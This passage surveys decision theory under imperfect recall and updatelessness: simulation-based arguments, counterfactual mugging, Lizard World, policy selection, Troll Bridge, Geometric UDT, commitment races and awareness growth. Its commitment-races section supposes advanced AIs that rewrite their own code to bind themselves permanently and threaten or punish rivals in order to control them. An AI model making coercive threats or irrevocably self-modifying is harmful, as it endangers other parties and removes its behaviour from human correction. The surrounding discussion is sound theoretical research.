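*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that whatever the agent forgets, the best policy passes the act-level test under both pairings that give 2/3, CDT with thirding and EDT with halving. The paper builds on work by Rachael Briggs and by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. For EDT with halving, the result is guaranteed only if the agent treats its choice as evidence about occasions that look exactly the same, and not about those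 that look even slightly different.

Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out exactly which policies pass the causal test. As Cooper and colleagues restate their theorem, a policy π passes if and only if

∂EU/∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every act a,

where the derivative measures how the policy's expected utility changes as the agent shifts a little probability towards a. The best policy must pass, because if any small shift raised its expected utility, it would not be the best. But a policy can also pass at the top of a lower hill, or even at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero too.

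The loss can be very large. In an earlier example, an agent saw a coin toss and chose $10 or $20, but received the money only if it would have chosen the same amount on the other result. If the $20 were $1 million, an agent that expects to choose $10 on the other result would still get nothing by switching on this one alone, so choosing $10 on both would pass the test.

Cooper and colleagues give an example in which the worst policy passes. Dorothea and her twin Theodora are prisoners who can each cooperate or testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, forgetting her first decision before she makes the second, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does and 2 if neither does. The twins think alike, and Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will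 cooperate each time with probability F = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Cooperating with probability p is then worth 2(1 − p) + 3F² to Dorothea.

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Expected utility | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Passes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Passes, but is the worst policy |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Passes, and is the best policy |
| 1 | 2.08 | Fails |

At 0.36, a small change in either direction would help, but the gain is so small relative to the change that the slope is zero.

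An agent could in principle list the policies that pass the causal test and choose the best of them, but that is no longer act-by-act reasoning, and it can be very hard. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This holds even when no run lasts more than three moves and all the agent's decisions look alike. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) reports that the problem stays hard even if the agent will accept a policy that is very nearly the best. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a policy that passes the causal test always exists, and a program can look for one by improving its current policy in small steps, but it may stop at a policy that small steps can't improve even though a better one exists.

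### Possibly being the simulation

The driver's problem has no predictor in it, but the same reasoning applies if a predictor makes its forecasts by running a copy of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that knows this can't be sure whether it is the original or the copy. Suppose it gives each a probability of one half. If it is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is the original, taking one box costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

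0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

and CDT recommends it. The agent doesn't need a precise probability, because one-boxing is better whenever the chance of being the copy is above about 0.1%.

The same model also covers a less accurate predictor. Cooper and colleagues suppose that the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the box at random, which makes its forecast right 75% of the time. A thirder then assigns a probability of one third to being the simulated copy, a halver assigns one quarter, and both take one box.

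The argument also works for counterfactual mugging. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, the predictor runs a copy of the agent, tells it that the coin landed tails, and asks it for $100. An agent that hears this request is equally likely to be the original after tails or the copy after heads. Paying costs the original $100, but if the copy pays, the original receives $10,000. The expected gain is therefore $4,950, the same as the expected value, before the toss, of a policy of paying. The agent updates in the normal way and still pays, because hearing "tails" doesn't rule out heads when a copy would hear the same thing.

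The agent must care about what the original receives, even if the agent is the copy. A copy that cared only about its own experiences would be indifferent to the $10,000 and would consider only the possible loss of $100. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a reading of forgetful agents, due to the mathematician John Isbell, that makes this condition explicit by treating the agent as an organisation whose members act at different times, cannot share what they know, and have the same interests. The condition is plausible for copies of one program with a goal outside themselves, but less so for a person who wants the money for their own use.

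The agent must also be unable to tell whether it is the copy or the original. Cooper and colleagues point out that if twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, each knows which twin they are, and the argument gives neither a reason to cooperate. In the mugging, an original that could recognise itself would refuse to pay. But if the predictor's copy lacked the sign that identified the original, refusing would also be the original's best policy, because the copy would still pay, and the original would collect on heads without losing $100 on tails.

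Act-by-act reasoning and updateless decision theory still disagree when the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. Suppose a psychologist uses a questionnaire to predict whether people would pay, and is right 60% of the time. Paying is the better policy whenever the accuracy is above 50.5%, so an updateless agent pays. A causal reasoner who has heard "tails" keeps the $100, because there is no simulated copy that it might be.

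Cooper and colleagues try to extend the argument to such cases by suggesting that the agent might identify with anything that acts as it does, including a prediction. They construct self-locating beliefs that give more weight to parts of the world whose behaviour responds more to the agent's policy. With these beliefs, the best policy always passes the causal test, provided that the responses vary smoothly with the policy. However, many sets of weights support exactly the same policies, and an agent that took the beliefs literally would suspect that it is a line in the psychologist's notes. The beliefs look more like a record of the policy's influence than an opinion about where the agent is. Cremin (2026) similarly shows in *Sleeping Newcomb* that an agent able to commit itself behaves just like an uncommitted agent with *incorrect* beliefs of a one-boxing kind.

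The extension fails altogether for some predictors whose response jumps as the agent's choice probabilities change. One such predictor reads the agent's program and rewards it only if it would choose each of two acts with probability exactly one half. No number of simulated choices would let a predictor distinguish exactly one half from every nearby probability, so the agent can't treat the forecast as the work of copies. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with jumps, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy pass the causal test. By reasonable they mean, roughly, that the agent takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy that might exist, and gives no weight to situations that can't occur.

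Even with real simulations, the agent can settle on a bad policy. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs three copies of the agent and puts in the million if at least two of them take one box. An agent that expects all its copies to take both boxes thinks it has a three-quarters chance of being a copy. But if only one copy switched to one box, the majority would still take both, and the original would lose $1,000 by leaving the second box. Two-boxing therefore passes the act-by-act test and earns $1,000. The best policy, which takes one box on all but about one occasion in 6,000, also passes and earns $1,000,000.

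## What a fixed prior costs an agent that has to learn

Puzzles like the counterfactual mugging specify a prior in which the agent is certain that the coin is fair and the predictor is honest. An agent outside a puzzle starts with a much vaguer prior and has to learn about coins and predictors for itself. Under UDT, it keeps scoring policies by that vague prior for as long as it exists.

An agent with a fixed prior still responds to evidence, as in the urn example, because its policy can depend on anything it observes. Yudkowsky describes updateless learning as reacting to new information the way one's earlier self would have wanted. On this view, an agent never needs to avoid information, because its policy can always prescribe the same act whatever it finds out.

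Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless reasoning, accepts this description but points out that the prior alone determines which acts will depend on which information, and that this varies from prior to prior. Suppose two agents see the coin in the counterfactual mugging land tails. One started with a probability of 0.5 for heads and the other with 0.005. Updateless agents pay a perfect predictor only if their prior probability of heads is above about 0.01, so the first pays and the second refuses. Two act-level choosers who disagreed about the coin would have agreed once they saw it land, but these two will never agree on whether to pay, because neither is missing any evidence.

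### The same coin every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Abram Demski, 2024) illustrates the drawback by repeating the mugging. The coin has landed tails and the agent has paid its $100. A week later the predictor asks for another $100 based on the same toss, and says it will do so every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, the agent would have received $10,000 for every week in which it would have paid on tails.

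Let a dollar next week be worth d dollars today, with d below 1. A policy of paying for the first k weeks and then stopping is worth

$4,950 × (1 + d + d² + … + dᵏ⁻¹)

under the prior. This always grows with k, so the best policy never stops. After a hundred weeks the agent has handed over $10,000 and received nothing, and the reason for paying in the next week is exactly as strong as it was in the first.

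Not everyone finds this disturbing. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* compared it to a single mugging in which the predictor asks for a recurring payment, and Demski conceded that the scenario mostly persuades people who already share the intuition. The agent learns nothing about the coin after the first week, so if the first payment was right, the later ones seem right too.

The example does differ from one in which the predictor tosses a fresh coin every week. In the weekly version, about half the weeks bring in $10,000, so an agent that kept records would see that paying is profitable. Demski wants a learning agent to discover this and pay. With a single coin that has landed tails, the agent could never find a profit in its records.

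### Lizard World

Demski's other example uses a prior that gives a probability of one half to living on Earth and one half to living in Lizard World, where the lizards admire updating for its own sake. They richly reward any agent whose policy matches what an updating agent would do, apart from what it does to win this reward. An agent that updates refuses counterfactual muggings, so the lizards reward a policy of refusing them on Earth. This example doesn't depend on how anyone feels about a long series of payments.

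Let w be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the reward, and suppose that the agent will face one mugging if it lives on Earth. Refusing is the better policy when

w × R > (1 − w) × $4,950.

If w is one half, any reward above $4,950 is enough. If w is one in a million, the reward must be above about $4.95 billion. These thresholds stay the same even if the agent has lived on Earth for years and has overwhelming evidence that it isn't in Lizard World, because w is the prior probability.

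Leaving the lizards out of the prior would not suit an agent that has to learn what kind of world it lives in. Such an agent needs a broad prior, since it can never come to believe something that started with a probability of zero. The usual theoretical choice is the Solomonoff distribution, which gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, including a great many strange ones, and more to those with shorter programs. The standard claim that an updateless agent pays in the counterfactual mugging therefore depends on the unstated assumption that the agent has learned it faces this problem and that nothing else in its prior favors refusing to pay. Demski thinks this assumption is implausible for an agent with a broad prior.

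An agent that updates can also be misled by a strange hypothesis. A commenter suggested a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples. Nothing anyone sees in life is evidence against this god, so updating doesn't rule it out. An updateless agent has this problem too, along with the problem of worlds like the lizards', which its evidence has already ruled out.

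A better objection is that for every Lizard World there may be an opposite world that rewards paying, so that the two cancel. Demski accepted that the original argument had overstated the danger, but doubted that everything would cancel. The cancellation would have to be nearly exact. Suppose two opposite worlds each offer a reward of $1 trillion and each have a probability of about one in a million. Each then contributes about $1 million to the expected value. If one is 1% more probable than the other, a difference of $10,000 remains, which is twice what the mugging on Earth is worth. Capping utility would shrink these numbers, but it wouldn't make the lizards irrelevant.

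### Two conditions on learning

P₀ is the agent's original prior, and Pₙ is what that prior would become after updating on the first n observations. Demski states two conditions that an agent might have to meet to count as learning.

Learning-UDT: for every n there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility under Pₙ.

Eventual Learning: at each time t the agent follows UDT with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) keeps growing without limit.

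Learning-UDT is in effect a restriction on priors. It applies to P₀ and to every later Pₙ, so the same acts must eventually be best under all of them. In the mugging on a single coin, paying every week is best under P₀, but refusing every week is best under the beliefs that include the toss, so no behavior can satisfy the condition. A prior dominated by Lizard World fails in much the same way, because under it the agent should refuse muggings that it would want to accept once it knew it was on Earth. The condition can hold only if an agent's acts in one possible history eventually stop affecting what it gets in another. Demski left open whether any prior can meet the condition and still be broad enough to learn about predictors.

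Eventual Learning allows any prior and changes the decision theory instead. The agent acts on out-of-date beliefs, but every observation eventually enters them. Suppose it makes one observation a week, acts in week t on its beliefs from week f(t), and sees the coin land tails in week 10. If f(t) is half of t, the beliefs it acts on first include the toss in week 20, so it pays ten times and then stops. If f(t) is the logarithm of t to base 2, they don't include the toss until week 1,024, by which time the agent has paid $101,400. If there is a new toss each week, the agent keeps paying. In week 30, with f(t) at half of t, it uses its beliefs from week 15, which include plenty of evidence about the predictor but not the latest toss.

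The condition doesn't say how fast f should grow, and ordinary updating, with f(t) = t, also satisfies it. Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show how easily UDT can fail to learn, and doesn't claim that rational agents must obey the condition.

An agent that will stop paying in week 20 has a reason, judged by its prior, to rewrite itself now so that it keeps paying. Defenders of UDT consider this a serious defect, because they want a theory that an agent would never choose to replace. In 2024 Demski could answer that nobody had proved UDT to be such a theory either. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched a proof in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They assume that an agent is rewarded or punished only for its outward behaviour. Then for any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewrite and so has the same expected utility.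 An agent that picks the best whole policy (UDT 1.1) therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

For UDT 1.0, which picks one act at a time, they also have to assume that each act of a better policy looks at least as good on its own. This excludes coordination failures like those of the two numbered copies. They call the assumption bold and unjustifiable, and look for weaker ones. A commenter on Demski's 2024 post had raised a doubt about any proof of this kind. A person programming an AI today probably decides much as other people would, but the AI, acting a thousand years later, may decide much as other advanced AIs would. Choosing an act in advance could then be evidence of different things than choosing it when the time comes. Demski replied that a proof would need an assumption to exclude this.

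Even if we grant all the assumptions, the theorems measure everything by the agent's own prior, so an agent whose behavior on Earth depends on the lizards would be just as content not to change.

### Uncertainty about a calculation

The predictor can use a distant binary digit of π instead of a coin. It asks the agent for $100 if the digit is 1. If the digit is 0, it pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on a 1. Before anyone has calculated the digit, it seems reasonable to give each value a probability of one half, and the argument for paying looks the same as with the coin. An agent that pays even after calculating that the digit is 1 is logically updateless, meaning that it doesn't update on the results of calculations or on what it observes.

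This is stranger than ignoring a coin, which could have landed heads. The digit could never have been 0, and an agent with enough time could have known that from the start. One of Demski's readers was willing to pay in every single-coin mugging but leaned towards never paying in the version with π, because a world with a different digit would be inconsistent. Yet the agent has the same motive to pay as it did with the coin, since before doing the calculation it would want to be the kind of agent that pays.

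Logical updatelessness is also harder to build. A policy for coin flips can be a short list, and the agent that writes it understands everything on it. An agent that hasn't done its mathematics yet can't list what it would do after every possible theorem, so it has to hand control to a later version of itself that knows more mathematics and whose reasoning it can't follow in advance. Its prior is also a problem, because an agent that had done no mathematics couldn't calculate the expected utility of anything.

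### Choosing the policy early

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposed a compromise in which the agent thinks for a while, fixes a policy, and then thinks for much longer before acting on it. The proposal uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It sets these probabilities like prices in a betting market, so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

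Write Lₙ for the inductor's beliefs after n steps, and let f(n) be a much smaller number than n, such as its logarithm. A policy here is a program that takes the later beliefs Lₙ and returns an act. The agent

1. runs the inductor for f(n) steps,
2. finds the policy π with the highest expected utility, conditional on choosing π, according to the early beliefs,
3. runs the inductor for the full n steps and does π(Lₙ).

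The agent therefore uses its early beliefs to decide how to use its later ones. On rare occasions it also picks a policy at random, which is called exploration. Without exploration, an agent that wrongly believed a good option was terrible might always avoid it and never discover the mistake.

If the digit of π is too hard to compute in f(n) steps, the agent's early beliefs give it a probability of about one half, so the agent selects a policy of paying. The agent's later beliefs include the digit, but the policy doesn't use it.

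The method also works in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor has less computing power than the agent, so the agent can work out exactly what is in the opaque box before choosing. An act-level chooser would then take both boxes, and even a weak predictor could foresee that and leave the opaque box empty. If the agent fixes its policy early enough, the predictor has time to work it out, and the best policy is to take one box. But if the predictor puts in the million whenever it is at least 95% sure the agent will take one box, the agent can do slightly better than always taking one box by doing so with a probability just above 95%.

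Demski describes an agent whose creator examined its program and ran it only because it would predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers, but would rather do so than never have existed. An agent that already knows it exists has nothing to gain by planting them. Policy selection gives the right answer, which is to plant the flowers, only if the agent's early beliefs leave its own existence in doubt. They won't if its makers have built facts about the agent into its axioms.

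All of this depends on f, which the theory doesn't determine. Suppose the digit of π takes 1,000 steps to compute, and the agent can run a million. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent chooses its policy after 1,000 steps, when it already knows the digit, and refuses to pay. If f(n) is the logarithm to base 2, it chooses after about 20 steps. It doesn't know the digit yet, but it knows little else either, and its opinion of policies may be absurd. Demski called the method a "dirty hack" that nonetheless solved more problems than any other known at the time.

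### Troll Bridge

The method fails on a problem called Troll Bridge for every f. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying where it is. A troll destroys the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if and only if the agent crosses because it is exploring. Crossing deliberately is safe, so the agent should cross.

Demski's argument that it won't relies on Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Suppose the agent has proved "if I cross, I get 0" by the time it chooses its policy. It will then choose a policy of staying put and will cross only when exploring. Whenever it does cross, the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0, so the statement would be true if it were provable. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the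 statement. From then on, it crosses only when exploring.

A smaller f only delays this, because any f that keeps growing eventually gives the agent enough time to find the proof. Demski offered the argument as a sketch. The researcher Paul Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial money were determined to cross. Demski answered that such a trader would lose everything once the market treated the statement as proved, but was less sure about inductors that only move quickly towards what has been proved. If the argument holds, starting with sensible beliefs about the bridge doesn't help.

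### The trade-off between learning and strategy

Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage to policy selection, so that very early beliefs would determine how slightly later beliefs determine the policy. Demski thought it better to find out which facts people would want an agent to disregard. His reason was that an AI can end up under the control of "entities which we don't think of as existing" if it updates too little, and can miss opportunities to cooperate if it updates too much.

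In the same discussion under *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Soto replies that no number of stages can solve the problem in general. The agent's early beliefs are unreliable because it hasn't updated on enough, and its later ones are strategically harmful because it has updated on too much. It could draw the line in the right place only if it already knew which information it wanted to use. To know that, it would have to have already thought about the information, or have been lucky in its prior.

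An agent can't solve this problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. Suppose it computes the digit of π, finds that it is 1, and only then considers whether to disregard it. If its decision depends on the digit, the agent will see that paying brings it nothing and refuse, and the predictor will have foreseen this. If the decision doesn't depend on the digit, the agent is following a rule that its earlier beliefs selected.

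The conflict would disappear if the agent could foresee every use of the digit. Its policy could then be to use the digit if a quiz host asks for it and disregard it if a predictor asks for money. Soto agrees, but says that agents usually don't know which situations they will face or how a piece of information will help, so they have to decide from early beliefs how to treat whole classes of information. Soto also thinks similar conflicts are common in bargaining, where a party that learns about its rival's plans may become easier to pressure.

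In the discussion of the repeated mugging, Demski suggested that an agent could take the offer some of the time and so get part of the benefit of both approaches. A critic answered that this uses each approach on some occasions but never combines them on the same occasion. Demski rightly saw no conflict between the two claims. Soto's argument rules out a method that works well from every possible prior but, as Soto acknowledges, not one that works well from the priors that people or machines are likely to have.

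### Updating on calculations but not on observations

An agent could update on everything it calculates and on nothing it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays when the predictor tosses a coin. But it loses the mugging that uses π, and also Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor, because it can calculate what the weak predictor did. Supporters consider this acceptable because they expect such problems to be rare. A review of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* similarly holds that an agent should rely on its prior about physics but learn about logic. The reviewer believes that a precise version of this would imply something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved it.

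Soto objects that the distinction between calculating and observing isn't sharp. An agent that reads the digit of π off a calculator's screen has arguably done both. Soto also doubts that other agents will respect the distinction if some of them can gain by disregarding calculations as well and committing first. More basically, this remedy doesn't address the examples that started the argument, because the agent knows from observation that it lives on Earth and that the coin landed tails.

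### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's preferred remedy is to treat the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a negotiation, so that none of them gets everything. In a small example, the agent has $500 and the predictor will visit it five times about the same coin. The agent chooses how often to pay by multiplying the amount it would end up with on heads by the amount it would end up with on tails, and maximising the result.

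| Times the agent pays | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4.20 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6.10 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Paying twice is best. Maximising expected wealth would mean paying all five times, because under the prior each extra $10,000 on heads is traded for the same $100 on tails, however poor the agent on tails has become.

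Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, turns this into a general rule. Divide the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. Let π_b be the policy of an agent that updates in the ordinary way, which serves as the fallback if the hypotheses can't agree. Then choose the policy π that maximises the product, over all the hypotheses, of

E[U | Hᵢ, π] − E[U | Hᵢ, π_b].

Each factor is what a hypothesis gains from the deal compared with ordinary updating. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of how parties would divide the gains from an agreement.

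The table assumes that disagreement leaves the agent with a final wealth of $0, but an agent that updates refuses to pay and keeps its $500. Suppose the fallback is $500 instead. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, any payment leaves the agent with less than $500 under tails, so there is no deal, and the agent refuses even a single counterfactual mugging. If one hypothesis covers the whole fair coin, each payment gains $4,950 on average, and the agent pays all five times. How one divides the prior into hypotheses therefore determines which facts the agent disregards. Demski suggests giving more probable hypotheses more weight in the product, to make the division matter less, but this wouldn't help here because paying gains nothing under tails, whatever weight tails has.

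The rule is meant for a different kind of case, in which people build a very powerful AI without knowing how to specify what they value. Suppose they value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and the AI will find out which within seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Demski compares two kinds of hypothesis about what people value. Under the first, only what happens in the world where the hypothesis is true matters. Under the second, called "nosy neighbors", what the AI would have done in the other world matters equally.

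| The AI's policy | Each hypothesis cares about its own world | Each hypothesis cares about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they turn out not to value | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, UDT recommends finding out what people value and making that. In the right-hand column, it recommends making rainbows even after the AI has learned that people value puppies. Under Geometric UDT, the fallback is to make what people turn out to value, which is worth 100 to the rainbow hypothesis and 90 to the puppy hypothesis. Any policy that gave one hypothesis more would give the other less, so the AI keeps to the fallback and makes puppies once it learns that people value them.

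A commenter objected that always making rainbows is correct on these assumptions. If each hypothesis gives both worlds equal weight, there is no point in finding out which world is real, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that it depends on what the probabilities mean. If people care half about rainbows and half about puppies, the AI should make rainbows. If they have one true set of values but don't know which it is, Demski would rather have an AI that does well by the true values. The prior alone can't settle which description is right, and this disagreement is more basic than the choice of formula.

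Geometric UDT also has technical problems. If two hypotheses are exactly opposed, so that any gain for one is a loss for the other, no fair deal can raise the product above zero, and a single such pair stops all the other hypotheses from trading. A broad prior may contain an exact opposite for every hypothesis, in which case no deal would benefit them all. Demski suggests that a large enough coalition of hypotheses might have to bargain without the rest. Another commenter noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the formula as written could select a policy that is worse for both parties. Excluding policies that leave any hypothesis worse off than the fallback would fix this. LessWrong's page on this line of work, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, listed nothing later than Geometric UDT when Demski last edited it in May 2026.

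### Worlds in which little information is harmful

The remaining approach restricts the worlds the agent must handle. A researcher who writes as Diffractor argues that work on UDT stalled because it allowed the world to respond to a policy in any way. For any policy, there is a possible world that rewards an agent for following it exactly and punishes any departure. No agent could learn to do well in all such worlds, because learning about one policy would reveal nothing about the others.

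Learning theory faces a similar problem with traps, which are mistakes an agent can't undo. Someone who samples every unknown mushroom will eventually eat a deadly one, but someone who never samples any won't learn which are good. Theorists therefore usually prove their results for worlds with few or no traps, although the real world does contain them. Diffractor has worked on algorithms for updateless choice that make the corresponding assumption, that the agent won't come across much information it would be better off not using. According to Soto, the results suggest that under this assumption good updateless policies aren't very hard to compute and do well in the long run.

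Demski sees some hope of justifying such an assumption. The links between possible histories exist only in the agent's beliefs about predictors and simulations, and an agent with limited computing power can believe in only so many links at a time. But Demski grants that a Lizard World could exist, as could a predictor who returns every week about the same coin. An agent built on the assumption would have no guarantee of doing well if it met either one.

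## Revising a commitment after discovering a new possibility

Lizard World distorts an updateless agent's choices because the agent's prior includes it, but a prior can also cause problems by omitting a possibility. An agent may make a commitment and only later think of something that would have changed its choice. It then has to decide whether the commitment still binds it. Thinking longer before committing would make this less common, but an agent with rivals may not be able to wait.

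### Commitment races

A commitment race is a situation in which every agent wants to commit before the others do. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how such races arise among agents who choose purely by expected consequences. These agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to any credible threat, whatever its history. The agent that commits first can therefore largely control what the others do. An agent moves second if it learns of a rival's commitment, or works it out, before making its own, regardless of which commitment came earlier in time.

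The agents face the same incentives as drivers in a game of Chicken, and committing early is the equivalent of driving on. Each agent does best by committing while the other is still thinking, but both would be safer if they waited until they knew more.

Commitments made in ignorance can clash even if each is reasonable. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that have modified themselves to punish bullying. One thinks that asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose the two AIs are dividing $10 and one of them has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI two thirds of its maximum, which is $6.67 for the AI that could use all $10 and $3.33 for the other. If each AI has adopted the rule that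 favours it, they claim $11.67 between them, and each is committed to punishing the other for bullying.

Damaging threats are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo gives reasons to expect more of them among advanced AI systems. Such a system could bind itself permanently by altering its own code, might more easily convince others that it had done so, and might have little reputation to protect. Becoming updateless would be like making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big, but recalls once resolving to be updateless and later being glad that the resolution wasn't binding.

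### Chicken against a driver who never swerves

In their 2023 post *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do if it becomes aware of something important after committing. They work through a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor, in which each can swerve or "dare" (drive on). The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before she chooses hers. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

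A normal predictor foresees Alice's policy perfectly and makes its best reply, so it dares if she would swerve in response and swerves if she would dare regardless. Her best policy is therefore to always dare, even though swerving would be the better act if she ever saw the predictor dare.

A "crazy" predictor dares regardless of her policy. It needn't be irrational, since it might have unusual preferences or an earlier commitment based on some principle of fairness. Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

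| What Alice does when dared | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dares | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is the better policy once p exceeds 1/10. If p is 0.05, always daring has an expected payoff of −0.5, so an updateless Alice dares even though she will crash in the one case in twenty where the predictor is crazy. An agent that updates will swerve whenever the predictor dares, regardless of p. Normal predictors foresee this and dare, so that agent always gets −1.

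Now suppose that Alice has never thought of a crazy predictor. Her prior contains only normal predictors, so always daring seems certain to bring her 0, and she expects never to see the predictor dare. Then it does dare, and she realizes that some predictors might dare whatever her policy is.

### Keeping the plan or revising it

An agent is closed-mindedly updateless if it ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. If Alice is such an agent, she dares and crashes. She has been consistent, but her plan was best only under a prior that she now knows omitted something important. An agent also can't always keep to its plan. If it discovers a rule of the game that makes the planned act impossible, it needs another way to choose, such as picking the possible plan closest to the original.

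An open-minded agent instead revises its prior. It asks what probability it should have given the new possibility at the outset, had it been aware of it. This differs from updating because the agent doesn't treat what it has just seen as evidence. It then adopts the policy that would have been best under the revised prior, among those consistent with its past actions. Suppose Alice decides that she should have considered the two types equally likely. Always daring is then worth −5 and swerving when dared is worth −1, so she swerves. If she decides that she should have given the crazy type only 5%, she dares, even though a crash is now very likely. Macé and colleagues call this version ex ante optimal.

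A normal predictor can take advantage of it. The predictor foresees that daring will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares. Alice gets −1, whereas the predictor would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some adversary does best by making the agent aware of something, and the agent's new best policy then does worse against that adversary than its old one would have.

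They also define an unexploitable open-minded agent, which revises its policy in the same way unless doing so would make it exploitable. In that case, it keeps to a policy it accepted before the discovery.

Alice can't be both ex ante optimal and unexploitable if her revised p is above 1/10. Swerving when dared is best under the revised prior, but it gives normal predictors a reason to dare. Always daring deters them, but if p is one half, she loses 5 on average instead of 1. If p is below 1/10, she dares either way, so there is no conflict. More generally, the two properties can conflict when an adversary can reveal something that changes the agent's mind in the adversary's favour. The change must hurt the agent against that adversary but help it on average across all the opponents it might have faced.

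Randomising makes the conflict rarer. Suppose a normal predictor gets 3 for daring when Alice swerves, 1 for swerving when she dares and 0 for a crash, as in the earlier table for Chicken. If Alice dares slightly more than two thirds of the time when dared, the predictor averages slightly less than 1 by daring, so it swerves. Against a crazy predictor she now averages about −7 instead of −10. Randomising this way is better than always swerving when dared if p is below about 1/7. Above that, she again has to choose between doing what is best on average and being safe from exploitation.

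Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version. If Alice accepts her revised prior, she can avoid exploitation only by following a policy she considers worse overall. If she had thought of crazy predictors from the beginning and given them more than 10% probability, she would have planned to swerve when dared, and normal predictors would still have dared her. The discovery therefore only brings her to the result she would have had with full awareness from the start. This argument is good as long as the revised prior is sensible.

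It is unsettled whether an open-minded agent would choose to make itself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think the agent might do so if being closed-minded took less computation, if it expected to acquire beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, or if other agents could predict a closed-minded policy more easily and so took it more seriously.

### What the revised prior should be

The best-known rule for revising probabilities after awareness growth is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. Let c be the agent's probabilities before the discovery and c′ its probabilities afterwards. For any two incompatible possibilities X and Y that the agent already knew of,

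c′(X) / c′(Y) = c(X) / c(Y).

Suppose Alice already knew of normal predictors and of timid ones that always swerve, and gave them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If she now gives crazy predictors a probability of 0.2, the other two probabilities shrink to 0.6 and 0.2, keeping their ratio at three to one. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) extended the theory to discoveries that also rule out states the agent had considered possible. But the rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, so it can't settle whether p is above 1/10.

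Philosophers also dispute what the rule does settle. In an example of Anna Mahtani's, a guest in a flat hears someone singing in the shower. The guest thinks it is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, a tenant. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant. Before this, "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" each had a probability of one half. If their ratio can't change, they must stay equal, which leaves no probability that the other tenant is singing. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction on the rule gives the right results.

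In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) gives a counterexample even to a version restricted to the most specific possibilities the agent knew of. Someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics assigns probability one third each to Jan's being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. On learning that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, they might reasonably assign one quarter to each of the four positions, which makes Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative. One could object that subdividing a group doesn't make it larger, but Pettigrew needs to claim only that this response is permissible.

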